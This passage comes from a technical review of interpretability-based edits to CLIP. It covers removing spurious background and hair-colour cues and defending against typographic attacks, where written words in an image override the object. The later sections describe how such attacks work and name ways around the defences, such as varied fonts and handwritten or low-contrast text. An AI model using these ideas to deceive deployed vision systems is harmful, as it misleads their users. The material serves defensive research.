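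Under the relaxed condition, the vanilla SAEs improved accuracy on the worst group in nine of twelve layers. At layer 5, CLIP correctly classified 91 more images of waterbirds on land, and a net of about 18 fewer images in the other groups. The gain for waterbirds on land is too large to attribute to chance, but CLIP still misclassified almost two-thirds of that group.

Training an SAE on the task's own images made no clear difference. The CelebA SAEs tied for the best score under the strict condition and reached 86.11% under the relaxed one, just behind the general-purpose SAE's 86.67%. The Waterbirds SAE, a Top-K SAE with 64 features per token, changed nothing under the strict condition and reached 30.22% under the relaxed one, about the same as the general-purpose SAE of the same type (30.84%).

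### What the controls rule out

Switching off random features changed almost nothing, except at layer 2 on Waterbirds, where it lowered overall accuracy from 68.81% to 64.2%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy stayed at 77.78% in all 58 cases under the strict condition and changed by at most two images under the relaxed one. However, random features are a weak control because few of them are active on any given token. A Top-K SAE with 64 active features uses about 0.13% of its dictionary on each token, so switching off 100 random features would remove, on average, about one active feature from every eight tokens. Random features that activate as often as the selected ones would be a fairer comparison.

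The coordinates are a more demanding control. On CelebA, zeroing them gained at most two images under the strict condition and five under the relaxed one (80.56%), compared with 16 for the best SAE. On Waterbirds, it had no effect at any layer. This supports the claim that SAE features isolate the cue better than coordinates do, but zero ablation suits features better because zero is their normal inactive value. A coordinate may never be near zero on real images, so setting it to zero can itself cause damage.

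### Where in the network to intervene

According to the paper's abstract, the best results come from the middle layers. The strict CelebA result (layers 7 and 8) and the relaxed Waterbirds result (layer 5) fit this. But the strict Waterbirds result comes from layer 2, near the start of the network, and the relaxed CelebA result comes from layer 9, near the end (the last layer is 11).

Joseph and colleagues suggest that the best layer depends on the cue. A diffuse cue such as a background may be easiest to remove early, before the network mixes it with other information, and a localized one such as hair colour may be easier to remove later. The relaxed results are consistent with this, since the three best layers for Waterbirds were 3, 5 and 6. But comparing two datasets isn't enough to confirm it, because they differ in much more than the size of the cue. Adding small and large cues to the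 same photographs would be a better test.

### Removing attention heads instead

An earlier method, from *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023), removed background cues without an SAE. It used attention heads, the parallel units within an attention block. Each head adds its own vector to the CLS token, so the researchers could compare that vector directly with CLIP's text vectors. For every head in the last four layers, they found the short descriptions that best accounted for the variation in its output. Some heads were specialized, for instance in colours, shapes or places.

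The researchers then hand-picked the heads related to location and replaced each head's direct contribution to the output with its average. They needed no labelled Waterbirds images to choose the heads. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, with the best of five random trials as a control. The last column comes from a rerun of the method in *Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025).

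| Model | Unmodified | Ten random heads removed | Location heads removed | Rerun, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 45.6% | 52.3% | 57.5% | 49.7% → 62.3% |
| ViT-L/14 | 47.7% | 57.7% | 72.9% | 44.5% → 61.8% |
| ViT-H/14 | 37.2% | 37.0% | 43.3% | 50.3% → 58.7% |

All of these gains are larger than the SAE's strict gain of 2.2 points, but only those for ViT-L/14 are larger than its relaxed gain of 14.2. They also come from different CLIP models with much higher starting points. The worst group was landbirds on water for ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 in the original study, but waterbirds on land for ViT-H/14, as in the SAE experiment. The gain for ViT-H/14 was only 6.1 points, less than half the SAE's relaxed gain. The SAE paper, which Gandelsman also coauthored, doesn't compare the two methods on the same model.

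Gandelsman and colleagues report accuracy for all four groups, which the SAE results lack. This matters because worst-group accuracy can rise even if CLIP relies on the background as much as before. For example, an edit that makes CLIP answer "waterbird" more often will get more waterbirds on land right. A smaller accuracy gap between backgrounds for the same kind of bird is better evidence that CLIP relies less on the background. In ViT-L/14, removing the heads narrowed that gap from 47 to 22 points for landbirds and from 27 to 14 for waterbirds. Without the same breakdown for the SAEs, we can't rule out that some of their gain comes from a general shift towards "waterbird".

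Yeo and colleagues found the harmful heads automatically, by comparing images of birds on the "wrong" background that CLIP misclassified with ones it classified correctly. They removed those heads and strengthened information about the bird in others, which brought worst-group accuracy to between 71% and 75% on all three models. Removal alone helped, but strengthening the useful information helped more. This suggests that zero ablation is limited because it removes bad cues without making CLIP better at recognizing birds.

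They also found that the head that best encodes the background is different from the one that links background to bird type. Joseph and colleagues' rule selects features by whether the cue is present, so it would tend to find components that encode the cue, even where the errors come from components that link the cue to the class.

### Later tests on the same problem

*Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) is the closest comparison in model size, as it also used ViT-B/32. The researchers split CLIP's final image vector into 50 concepts without an SAE and removed the background concepts. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 22.6%, so a dictionary of 49,152 features may be unnecessary for a cue as broad as the background.

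*SEM* (2026), by Guimard, Bartsch and colleagues, uses an SAE to edit the vectors of the class captions instead of the image vectors. One version doesn't require the user to specify the misleading cue. It compares how SAE features respond to descriptions of the classes and to 328 neutral captions, then suppresses the features with little relevance to the classes. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026), by Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, tested this version on a larger CLIP model, where it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 39.6% to 52.3% but lowered overall accuracy from 86.2% to 83.2%.

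In the same comparison, an ordinary linear classifier trained on CLIP's image vectors, without removing the cue, reached 73.67% on the worst group. Joseph and colleagues' paper doesn't include this baseline, though it would be a natural one because the classifier and their selection rule both need labelled training images. Mertia and colleagues' own method reached 81.95%. It learns to push apart images from different classes that CLIP represents very similarly, because such pairs usually share a misleading cue.

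SEM did comparatively well on UrbanCars, a dataset where both the background and an object near the car are misleading cues. Its worst-group accuracy was 61.29%, against 38.71% for the linear classifier. Several methods that remove a named cue did worse than the linear classifier, even when given correct descriptions of both cues. Mertia and colleagues suggest that the directions for the two cues overlap, so removing one leaves part of the other for the classifier to use. Joseph and colleagues tested one cue at a time, so their results don't show whether SAE features separate cues well enough to avoid this problem.

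To address social biases, *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposes selecting features with only the SAE's encoder and then projecting them out, and tests this on CelebA and another face dataset. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) describes training SAEs on face images without labels for gender, race or age, then using them to find and adjust features for those attributes.

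### Limiting new features during fine-tuning

A model can also pick up new cues when someone fine-tunes it, that is, trains it further for a particular task. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, by Morelli and colleagues (2026), uses an SAE to discourage this. The researchers trained the SAE on the original model's image vectors, froze it, and added a penalty to the fine-tuning loss:

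$$\lambda_{\text{resid}}\lVert\Delta r-W_d\,\Delta s\rVert_2^2+\frac{\lambda_{\text{add}}}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p}(1-m_k)\,|s_k|$$

Here $\Delta r$ is the change in the image vector, $\Delta s$ is the change in the activations of the SAE's $p$ features, and $W_d$ contains the features' directions. The first term penalizes changes that the SAE's features can't represent. In the second, $s_k$ is feature $k$'s activation after fine-tuning, and $m_k$ is 1 if the feature was already active on that image and 0 otherwise. The model can therefore reweight features that were already active but is penalized for adding others.

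The researchers didn't test their SAE penalty on Waterbirds or CelebA. On ViT-B/16 fine-tuned for ImageNet, it raised average accuracy on four altered versions of the dataset to 64.6%, from 59.1% with ordinary fine-tuning. A simple penalty on any change to the image vector, without an SAE, gave 64.5%. Both penalties scored 42.8% on the worst group in a set of satellite images, and the researchers call the SAE's advantage in accuracy marginal. The SAE penalty preserved more of the original features (an overlap of 0.78, compared with 0.67), and the researchers could use the SAE to see which features fine-tuning had strengthened. In one case, the model stopped mistaking a pirate ship for a schooner after its "pirate ship" feature became stronger than its "schooner" feature.

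## Defending CLIP against words written in images

Joseph and colleagues tested their SAEs on a third task, defending CLIP against typographic attacks. In a typographic attack, someone writes a misleading word in a picture, and CLIP names the word instead of the object.

### How a word overrides an object

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) described the attack in the year OpenAI introduced CLIP. In one example, a picture of a meerkat had the word "iPod" written over it eight times, and CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, had noticed that the model was learning to read and suggested the attack as a research topic.

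OpenAI attributed the weakness to training on images and text together, The Decoder reported. Pictures often contain writing, such as a brand name or a shop sign, and the caption may repeat it, so being able to read the writing helps an encoder match the picture with its caption. Training therefore moves images of the written word "tiger" towards the caption "a photo of a tiger", as it does images of real tigers. If a picture shows a dog and the word "tiger", both affect the image vector, and CLIP picks whichever caption is closer to that vector.

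Researchers usually test defences on three small sets of pictures, most of which show an object with a word on a sticky note. CLIP has to choose between the names of the objects and the words on the notes. RTA-100 has 1,000 images, the PAINT set has 110, and the Materzyńska set has 171 (some papers count 180). The last two sets are named after earlier defences.

### Three earlier defences

*Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau, 2022) trained a linear projection of CLIP's output vectors that keeps visual content and drops spelling. *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* (Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) introduced PAINT, which fine-tunes CLIP on images with added words and then takes a weighted average of the old and new weights. *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (Azuma and Matsui, 2023) left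 CLIP unchanged and learned a single token to put before the class name in each caption.

To train the token, Azuma and Matsui used pairs of ImageNet-100 images, one with a wrong word written on it and one without. One part of the loss rewards the right answer on the altered image, and the other penalizes any change in CLIP's answers on the original. On ViT-B/32, Defense-Prefix raised average accuracy on the three test sets from 46.8% to 64.5%, while the projection reached 63.6% and PAINT 55.0%. On ten ordinary datasets, Defense-Prefix lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, PAINT by 1.9 and the projection by 12.

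### Switching off the features for text

Joseph and colleagues also used ImageNet-100, adding a word to a copy of each image. They applied the selection rule from the hair-colour and background tests to the last layer, with the threshold $\tau$ set to 1. A threshold this high probably misses features that respond to one particular word, because such a feature is active on few of the images and its average stays low. To catch more features, the team extended the selected set $F$ with every feature whose direction $n_j$ was similar to that of a selected one:

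$$F^*=\Bigl\{\,j\;\Big|\;\max_{m\in F}\,\langle n_j,n_m\rangle>0.2\,\Bigr\}$$

The directions have length one, so the inner product is the cosine similarity. For two random directions in 768 dimensions, the cosine similarity has a standard deviation of about 0.04, so it would almost never reach the cut-off of 0.2.

The final set contained 495 of the 49,152 features, about 1%. Switching them off lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. The table shows the share of attacked images that CLIP classified correctly.

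| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT set | Materzyńska set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Defense-Prefix | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| SAE | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Defense-Prefix and SAE | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

The SAE clearly helps, but Joseph and colleagues have little support for describing the result as state of the art. On its own, the SAE beats Defense-Prefix only on the PAINT set, with 74 correct images out of 110 against 73. Combining the two matches the better method on RTA-100 and the PAINT set, and beats both on the Materzyńska set, an improvement of about nine images. The two defences may complement each other, because Defense-Prefix changes the caption vectors and the SAE changes the image vector.

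The paper gives no results for random features or coordinates on this task, so we can't tell how much the result depends on choosing the right features. The team also tested only the last layer, to keep the study simple. The abstract's claim that middle layers work best is therefore based on the other two tasks.

The last layer may be a poor place for this defence, because by then CLIP has processed the written word and mostly its meaning remains. A written "tiger" and a real tiger both have to move the image vector towards the same caption, so they may well activate some of the same features. Switching those features off would stop the attack but make real tigers harder to recognize. Intervening at an earlier layer could suppress the word before its representation mixes with the object's.

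### The heads that carry the word

Lorenz Hufe, a coauthor of the SAE paper, led a project that did this, *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025). The team first looked for the point where the written word reaches the CLS token. At every layer, they trained two linear probes, simple classifiers that each try to recover one piece of information from a vector. One probe predicted the object and the other the added word.

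Accuracy for the object rose gradually through the network. Accuracy for the word stayed low in the first half, then rose sharply and passed 99% by the last layer in every model. Attention blocks made both the object and the word easier to recover, while MLP blocks tended to make them harder. This suggested that attention heads carry the word from the patches to the CLS token.

To find the heads responsible, the researchers added words along the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured where each head directed the CLS token's attention. If $A_{h,t}(x)$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to patch $t$ of image $x$, the score is

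$$T_h=\sum_x\frac{\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{text}}A_{h,t}(x)}{\sum_t A_{h,t}(x)}$$

A few heads, all in the second half of the network, scored far above the rest. The word probe became accurate only after the layers containing these heads. In ViT-B, the highest-scoring head attended more to the patches when an image contained added text. It also did so on some unaltered photographs, which turned out to contain watermarks or copyright tags.

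The Dyslexify algorithm goes through the heads from the highest score to the lowest. It skips a head if removing it doesn't improve accuracy on attacked images. If removing the head does improve that accuracy but would bring accuracy on normal images a percentage point or more below the original model's, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it adds the head to the removal list. It also stops after ten skips in a row. Removing a head means setting its contribution to the CLS token to zero and leaving its contributions to the patch tokens unchanged. The algorithm removed 8 of 144 heads in ViT-B and 29 of 288 in ViT-L.

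| | ViT-B, no defence | ViT-B, Dyslexify | ViT-L, no defence | ViT-L, Defense-Prefix | ViT-L, Dyslexify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 | 56.3% | 68.3% | 54.4% | 62.2% | 71.0% |
| PAINT set | 58.2% | 72.7% | 61.8% | 71.8% | 76.4% |
| Materzyńska set | 53.9% | 85.0% | 50.6% | 82.8% | 60.6% |
| ImageNet-100, no added words | 74.4% | 75.0% | 79.8% | 81.7% | 79.5% |

On ViT-L, Dyslexify did better than Defense-Prefix on two sets and much worse on the third. Its main practical advantage is that it needs no gradient-based training, so it runs on models with over a billion parameters on a single 24 GB graphics card.

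Hufe and colleagues also tried Dyslexify on a CLIP model for diagnosing skin lesions. On one melanoma dataset, adding words to the images cut accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and Dyslexify raised it to 81.4%.

At a reviewer's suggestion, the researchers also tested a much simpler defence, using text-detection software to find the words in each image and blurring them before CLIP saw it. This beat Dyslexify on ImageNet-100 with added words for all five models, by 1.7 points on ViT-B and 10.8 on ViT-G, and barely affected accuracy on normal images. Blurring adds a step for every image, whereas Dyslexify removes heads only once. The test used standard typefaces, which are easy to detect, so the advantage may be smaller for handwriting. The SAE paper should still have included blurring as a baseline.

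### Finding the heads without labelled images

Dyslexify needs labelled images, and a head that attends to text doesn't necessarily pass on what the text says. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, a paper accepted at the computer vision conference ECCV, tried to measure both attention and content. They drew random directions $u$ in each head's output space and calculated, for every patch $j$,

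$$A_j\,\bigl(V_j(u)-F(u)\bigr)$$

Here $A_j$ is the attention on the patch, $V_j(u)$ is how strongly the patch's content points along $u$, and $F(u)$ is the attention-weighted average of $V_j(u)$ over all the tokens. The result is positive if more attention to that patch would strengthen $u$ in the head's output. A head's score is the share of this positive influence that comes from patches with text, adjusted for the number of such patches. In the last fifth of the network, the researchers selected heads that scored more than one standard deviation above their layer's average, then made the CLS token attend only to itself in those heads. The search took under a minute per model and used 1,280 images with added words and no class labels.

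The score averages over all the random directions, so it is better understood as a property of the whole head. Liu and colleagues compare the directions to lottery tickets, a few of which should line up with real concepts, but the score doesn't depend on finding those few.

In November 2026, the same group replaced the random directions with learned ones in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026). They trained a sparse transcoder with a separate encoder for each attention head, so that every feature belongs to one head. They scored the heads by text attribution, the same measure as before but applied to the learned features, and by clarity, the average similarity of the images that activate a feature. Clarity is low for features that respond to text, because a book cover and a street sign have little in common apart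 from the writing.

The table gives averages over five CLIP models, from ViT-B/16 to ViT-bigG/14. The row for random directions comes from the ECCV paper, and the other rows come from the November paper.

| Method | RTA-100 | PAINT set | Materzyńska set | ImageNet-100, no added words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 55.1% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 81.5% |
| Defense-Prefix | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 81.4% |
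| Dyslexify | 66.1% | 70.9% | 63.7% | 81.3% |
| Random directions | 71.7% | 74.7% | 78.7% | 81.0% |
| Transcoder, clarity score | 69.9% | 70.9% | 82.4% | 80.5% |
| Transcoder, text attribution | 70.8% | 71.6% | 75.8% | 81.1% |

The rows don't all use the same test images. On the Materzyńska set, the percentages for the transcoder and the undefended models are only possible with 160 images, while those for the other methods fit 180. Undefended accuracy on the 180 images averaged 51.3% in the ECCV paper, so the 160 seem to be harder and the mismatch probably doesn't favour the transcoder. The PAINT set has a similar mismatch, with 110 and 103 images. RTA-100 is the most reliable column, and all three newer methods beat Defense-Prefix on it by at least six points.

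The random directions did about as well as the trained transcoder, so the defence doesn't seem to need a learned dictionary. The November paper's own tests support this. When Liu and colleagues trained an ordinary transcoder that mixes the heads together, text attribution selected heads that worked slightly better (a gain of 14.4 points on ViT-B/16, compared with 12.5 for separate encoders). Separate encoders did help the clarity score, the only one of these methods that can pick heads without added text.

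The effect on accuracy depends heavily on which heads are removed. The researchers removed 20 random sets of heads from each model, each set the same size as the one chosen by the clarity score. On average, this changed accuracy on attacked ImageNet images by between −5.1 and +7.9 points, depending on the model. Removing the heads chosen by the clarity score raised accuracy by 12.8 to 23.3 points on a similar set of images.

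Replacing the added words with scrambled, unreadable characters gave almost the same ranking of heads on ViT-B/16 (a correlation of 0.98), so the score detects the look of writing rather than its meaning.

### Whether SAE steering has reached a ceiling

Liu and colleagues did not run the SAE defence, citing the availability of its code. Joseph and colleagues had reported results similar to those of Defense-Prefix, so Liu and colleagues suggest that SAE steering levels off at about that level of performance unless researchers also trace which components cause the problem.

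The published results don't show whether the SAE or the head-based defenses work better, because the base models differ. Joseph and colleagues used ViT-B/32, while the smallest model in the head-based studies was ViT-B/16. On RTA-100, the SAE raised accuracy from 66% to 72%, and Dyslexify raised ViT-B/16's accuracy from 56% to 68.3%. Comparing the final scores is unfair because the starting points differ, and comparing the gains is unfair because a model that starts lower has more errors to correct. Baselines can differ even for the same architecture. Undefended ViT-B/32 averaged 47% on the three datasets in Azuma and Matsui's tests and 61% in Joseph and colleagues', perhaps because the two teams used different pretrained weights or lists of labels.

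Both the SAE and transcoder studies tested Defense-Prefix, so it provides a rough common reference. On ViT-B/32, the SAE was within four points of Defense-Prefix on every set. On RTA-100, the transcoder with text attribution beat Defense-Prefix by 3 points on ViT-B/16 and by 12 points on the much larger ViT-H/14. Tests on a small model may therefore miss differences between methods that would appear on a larger one, and nobody has tried the SAE defence on a larger model. When the SAE and Defense-Prefix were combined on the Materzyńska set, the SAE corrected errors that Defense-Prefix left, which is also evidence against a shared upper limit on accuracy.

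If there is a ceiling, the choice of layer is a more likely cause than the SAE. A fair test would involve training SAEs on one of the larger models and switching off text features at several layers, including those just before and after the reading heads. Joseph and colleagues announced the release of their code and SAEs, but each of the five models in the November study would need new SAEs.

### What the defences cost and what they leave exposed

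A model that ignores writing is less useful for tasks that require reading. Hufe and colleagues measured this by having CLIP choose the word shown in an image from a short list. Dyslexify cut ViT-B's accuracy from 55.5% to 25.0% and ViT-L's from 65.8% to 35.5%. They recommend their models only where the risk of an attack outweighs the value of reading. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method has the same kind of drawback but leave measuring it to later work. The SAE paper reports only the drop on ImageNet, which hardly tests reading. Defense-Prefix leaves the image encoder unchanged, so users can avoid the drawback by removing the prefix when they need CLIP to read.

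Intervening only when an image seems to contain text can reduce the loss of accuracy on normal images. Liu and colleagues suppressed a selected head only if its output was unusually large compared with its output on text-free images. With the clarity score, this cut the average loss from 1.0 points to 0.2, but it also lowered accuracy on RTA-100 from 69.9% to 67.7%.

Dyslexify also protects only the CLS token, so the written word is still present in the spatial tokens, which LLaVA and similar systems rely on. The SAE defence acts at the last layer, so a system that takes its patch vectors from an earlier layer would bypass it.

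Liu and colleagues tested their ECCV method on three families of vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about images. These models often have no CLS token, so the researchers set the selected heads' output to zero on every token. On questions about images with misleading words, accuracy rose by 1.0 to 1.6 points for Qwen3-VL and 1.5 to 1.7 for Gemma 3, and hardly changed for InternVL3.5. These gains are much smaller than in CLIP, and they may not depend on finding the right heads. In a control from the November paper, removing random heads from the same layers worked equally well on the easy and medium questions. Removing the selected heads worked better only on the hard questions, by 28 correct answers out of 3,166.

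Most of these defences also can't be used by someone who can reach a model only through a company's interface. Defense-Prefix needs captions with class names, and the others need access to the model's weights or internal vectors. *QuISE* (2026) describes a defence that edits the image instead. It finds the text that influences the answer, makes two different versions of the image with irrelevant words in place of that text, and changes the original answer only if the model gives the same new answer to both.

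None of the head-based studies tested an attacker who knows about the defence. Hufe and colleagues argue that such a test isn't feasible because an attacker can't use gradients to optimize written text, but an attacker could try different fonts, sizes and positions until one works. Liu and colleagues list heavily warped, handwritten and low-contrast text as plausible ways around their method.
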